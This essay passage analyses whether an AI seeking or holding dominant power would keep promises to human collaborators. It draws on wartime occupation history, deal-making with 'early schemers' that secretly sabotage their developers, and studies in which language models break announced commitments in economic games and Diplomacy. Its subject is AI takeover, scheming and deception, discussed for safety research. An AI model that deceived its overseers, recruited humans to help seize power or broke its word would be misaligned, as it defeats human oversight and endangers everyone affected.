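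A dominant AI might give up almost nothing by keeping its promise, but it would still need some reason to keep it. If *V* and *R* are both zero, the AI breaks its promise whether *c* is 0.001 or 30. A low *c* only means that a very small reason would be enough. Hitler, for example, refused to make declarations about Europe's future that would have required little of him.

How hard the AI's promises would be to keep also depends on what it promised. It could easily provide a few thousand helpers with safety and luxuries. Giving them real political office would be harder, because a human governor with powers of his own could get in the AI's way. Judging by Mussert's case, helpers promised office would most likely get a title without power.

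Finnveden gives a better reason to expect rewards that take little of the giver's resources, but it applies to people. He thinks that if an AI helped humanity prevent a takeover, at least one person in a thousand would later want to repay it with at least a thousandth of their resources, even if nobody had promised anything. Many people would have some power, so a few grateful ones would be enough. If a single AI dominated, there would be no such minority to rely on, although a takeover by many AIs with different goals might leave one that was willing to reward its human helpers.

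An AI might also keep its promises because it thought that was right. Finnveden suggests that AIs could pick up moral rules from people, such as that it is wrong to deceive someone who sincerely offers to cooperate. The four quantities don't include this motive, so let *h* stand for the AI's own aversion to breaking its word. The condition for keeping a promise becomes *qV* + *R* + *h* > *c*. With *c* at 0.001, an *h* of only 0.01 would be enough. This aversion is probably a helper's best hope, and it would not require the AI to feel anything. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research similarly says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that AIs only need to act as if they can make deals.

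But the helper could not observe *h*, and an AI without any would claim to have plenty. An AI that asks for help in seizing power is presumably also deceiving the people who run it, which is evidence against a strong attachment to honesty. It might still keep promises to its own side, as Hitler seems to have done with other Nazis, but this would protect the helper only if the AI counted the helper as one of its own. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a later essay, points out that an AI might also break an agreement because it had since reflected on its values and revised them.

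Reputation would matter if the AI still had to deal with others. If several AIs shared power after a takeover and watched how each treated its allies, *R* might be well above *c*. An AI that expected a stronger one to overtake it might also want a general rule against robbing the weak. But this would protect human helpers only if the other AIs saw a broken promise to a human as a sign of how they would be treated themselves. The *Taxonomy* describes people who respect one another's property but feel free to take an AI's, and AIs could treat humans the same way. In occupied Europe, *R* was usually low even while Germany still needed helpers.

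A helper who could read the AI's intentions from its code or training would not have to rely on its promises. But training stores a language model's goals in a huge set of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. Stastny and colleagues expect much better tools for checking an early AI's motives, but mainly after the transition to a world centred on AI, which would be too late for the helper. And if people could reliably see what an AI intended, its developers would probably discover the plot too.

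Even a sincere promise might come from a copy of the AI that never gains the power to keep it. Vichy had a similar problem when it listened to Abetz, who could not make commitments on Hitler's behalf. A language model runs as many separate copies, which do not by default remember one another's conversations, and its developer may soon replace it. Stastny and colleagues say it is unclear how to make an AI honour a deal outside the conversation where it was made, though they are optimistic about finding a way. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines a simpler failure, in which a model promises something it cannot do.

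A helper could instead ask for payment in advance, if the AI had access to money. But the *Taxonomy* warns that money is worth little to an AI if people can confiscate it before the AI spends it, and a dominant AI could likewise confiscate a helper's money. Advance payment would be worth only what the helper could enjoy before the takeover, and the AI could not provide future safety in advance.

### Promises from people to AIs

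Stastny and colleagues apply Fearon's account of the commitment problem to "early schemers", AIs that secretly work against their developers but have no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI can expect more capable successors to replace it, so a deal may be its best option. If it revealed its misalignment or stopped sabotaging research, the developers would donate money to a foundation, whose trustees would spend it on whatever harmless things the AI wanted. Most of the money would probably stay in escrow until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

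The foundation is needed because an AI is not a legal person and cannot sue. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further and propose letting AIs own property and make enforceable contracts, so that humans and AIs would both gain more from continued trade than from conflict.

These arrangements would not protect a human helper, because nobody could enforce a contract or escrow against a dominant AI. Stastny and colleagues think an early AI might keep a deal that people cannot check for years, because the deal gives it a stake in a future under human control. That reason no longer applies once the AI is in control. Stastny and colleagues also expect a powerful AI that always wants more resources to ignore people's offers and try to take over.

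Finnveden shows how much distrust can reduce the value of a huge offer. In his example, people sincerely offer an AI half of all future resources. There might be a 50 per cent chance that they would follow through, and the AI might halve that chance because it could not trust the evidence. The offer would then be worth 12.5 per cent of future resources. He roughly estimates that this would be enough to deter the AI from attempting a takeover with a 10 per cent chance of success.

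A human helper could do the same calculation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI offers $100 million, has a one in five chance of taking over, and would have a one in twenty chance of paying if it did. The offer is worth $1 million on average, before counting the risk of prison and the harm a takeover could do to the helper and everyone else. Offering more might not help much. Stastny and colleagues note that an implausibly high offer can reduce credibility.

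### Do present language models keep promises?

Several experiments test whether language models do what they said they would when they could gain by doing otherwise. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play six games once each, in groups of three to five. In one game, players decide how many of their five tokens to put into a common pool, which grows by half before everyone shares it equally. The experimenters told the model what it and the others had "publicly announced", and the model then chose its move in private.

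On average, the models broke their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. They took 72.9 per cent of the opportunities to gain without harming the group, but only 38.4 per cent of those to gain by harming it.

The experiment's design may make the models look less trustworthy than they are. The experimenters assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not chosen to make. They also told the models to maximise their own payout. The design may also be why most models' written reasoning showed little awareness that they were breaking a promise.

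In a later study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models make a private plan, announce an action and then act, over ten rounds of each game. Most broken announcements were planned, including more than 90 per cent of those in the settings where deception was most common. But the same model could keep every announcement in one game and break almost all of them in another. Models also differed over whether an announcement was binding, which created gaps in their payoffs that lasted from the first round to the last.

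Diplomacy is closer to the wartime bargains. In this board game, seven powers fight over Europe and negotiate alliances that nobody can enforce. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, tracked the promises of four models that played France in eight games each. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2 per cent for Kimi-K2. It depended heavily on the type of promise:

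| Type of promise | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 25.3% | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| Defence | 34.1% | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
| Joint attack | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Support for another's units | 74.4% | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

The models most often kept promises of neutrality, which usually required a player to give up the least. This fits the role of *c* in the test. But the researchers counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and models often gave invalid support orders. Some of the apparent betrayals were therefore probably mistakes. Another language model, GPT-4o, identified the promises and judged whether the players had kept them. In a check on 50 messages, three such judges agreed only moderately.

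As they gained territory, nearly all the models increasingly rated the other players as enemies, though the game encourages this by rewarding conquest. But OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the others even when it had a large army. It beat Kimi-K2 by a clear margin when the players could not negotiate, but not when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's friendships may have made it reluctant to attack its allies.

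*SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that more than 98 per cent of the models' messages in Diplomacy matched their stated objectives. This seems more reassuring, but the figure doesn't measure whether the models later kept their promises.

These results are all weak evidence about how a dominant AI would behave. The models were playing for points and had no lasting power to win, and future systems will have different training. Good behaviour is especially hard to extrapolate. Yudkowsky similarly points out that people who seem to have no ambition to rule the universe have never been offered the chance.
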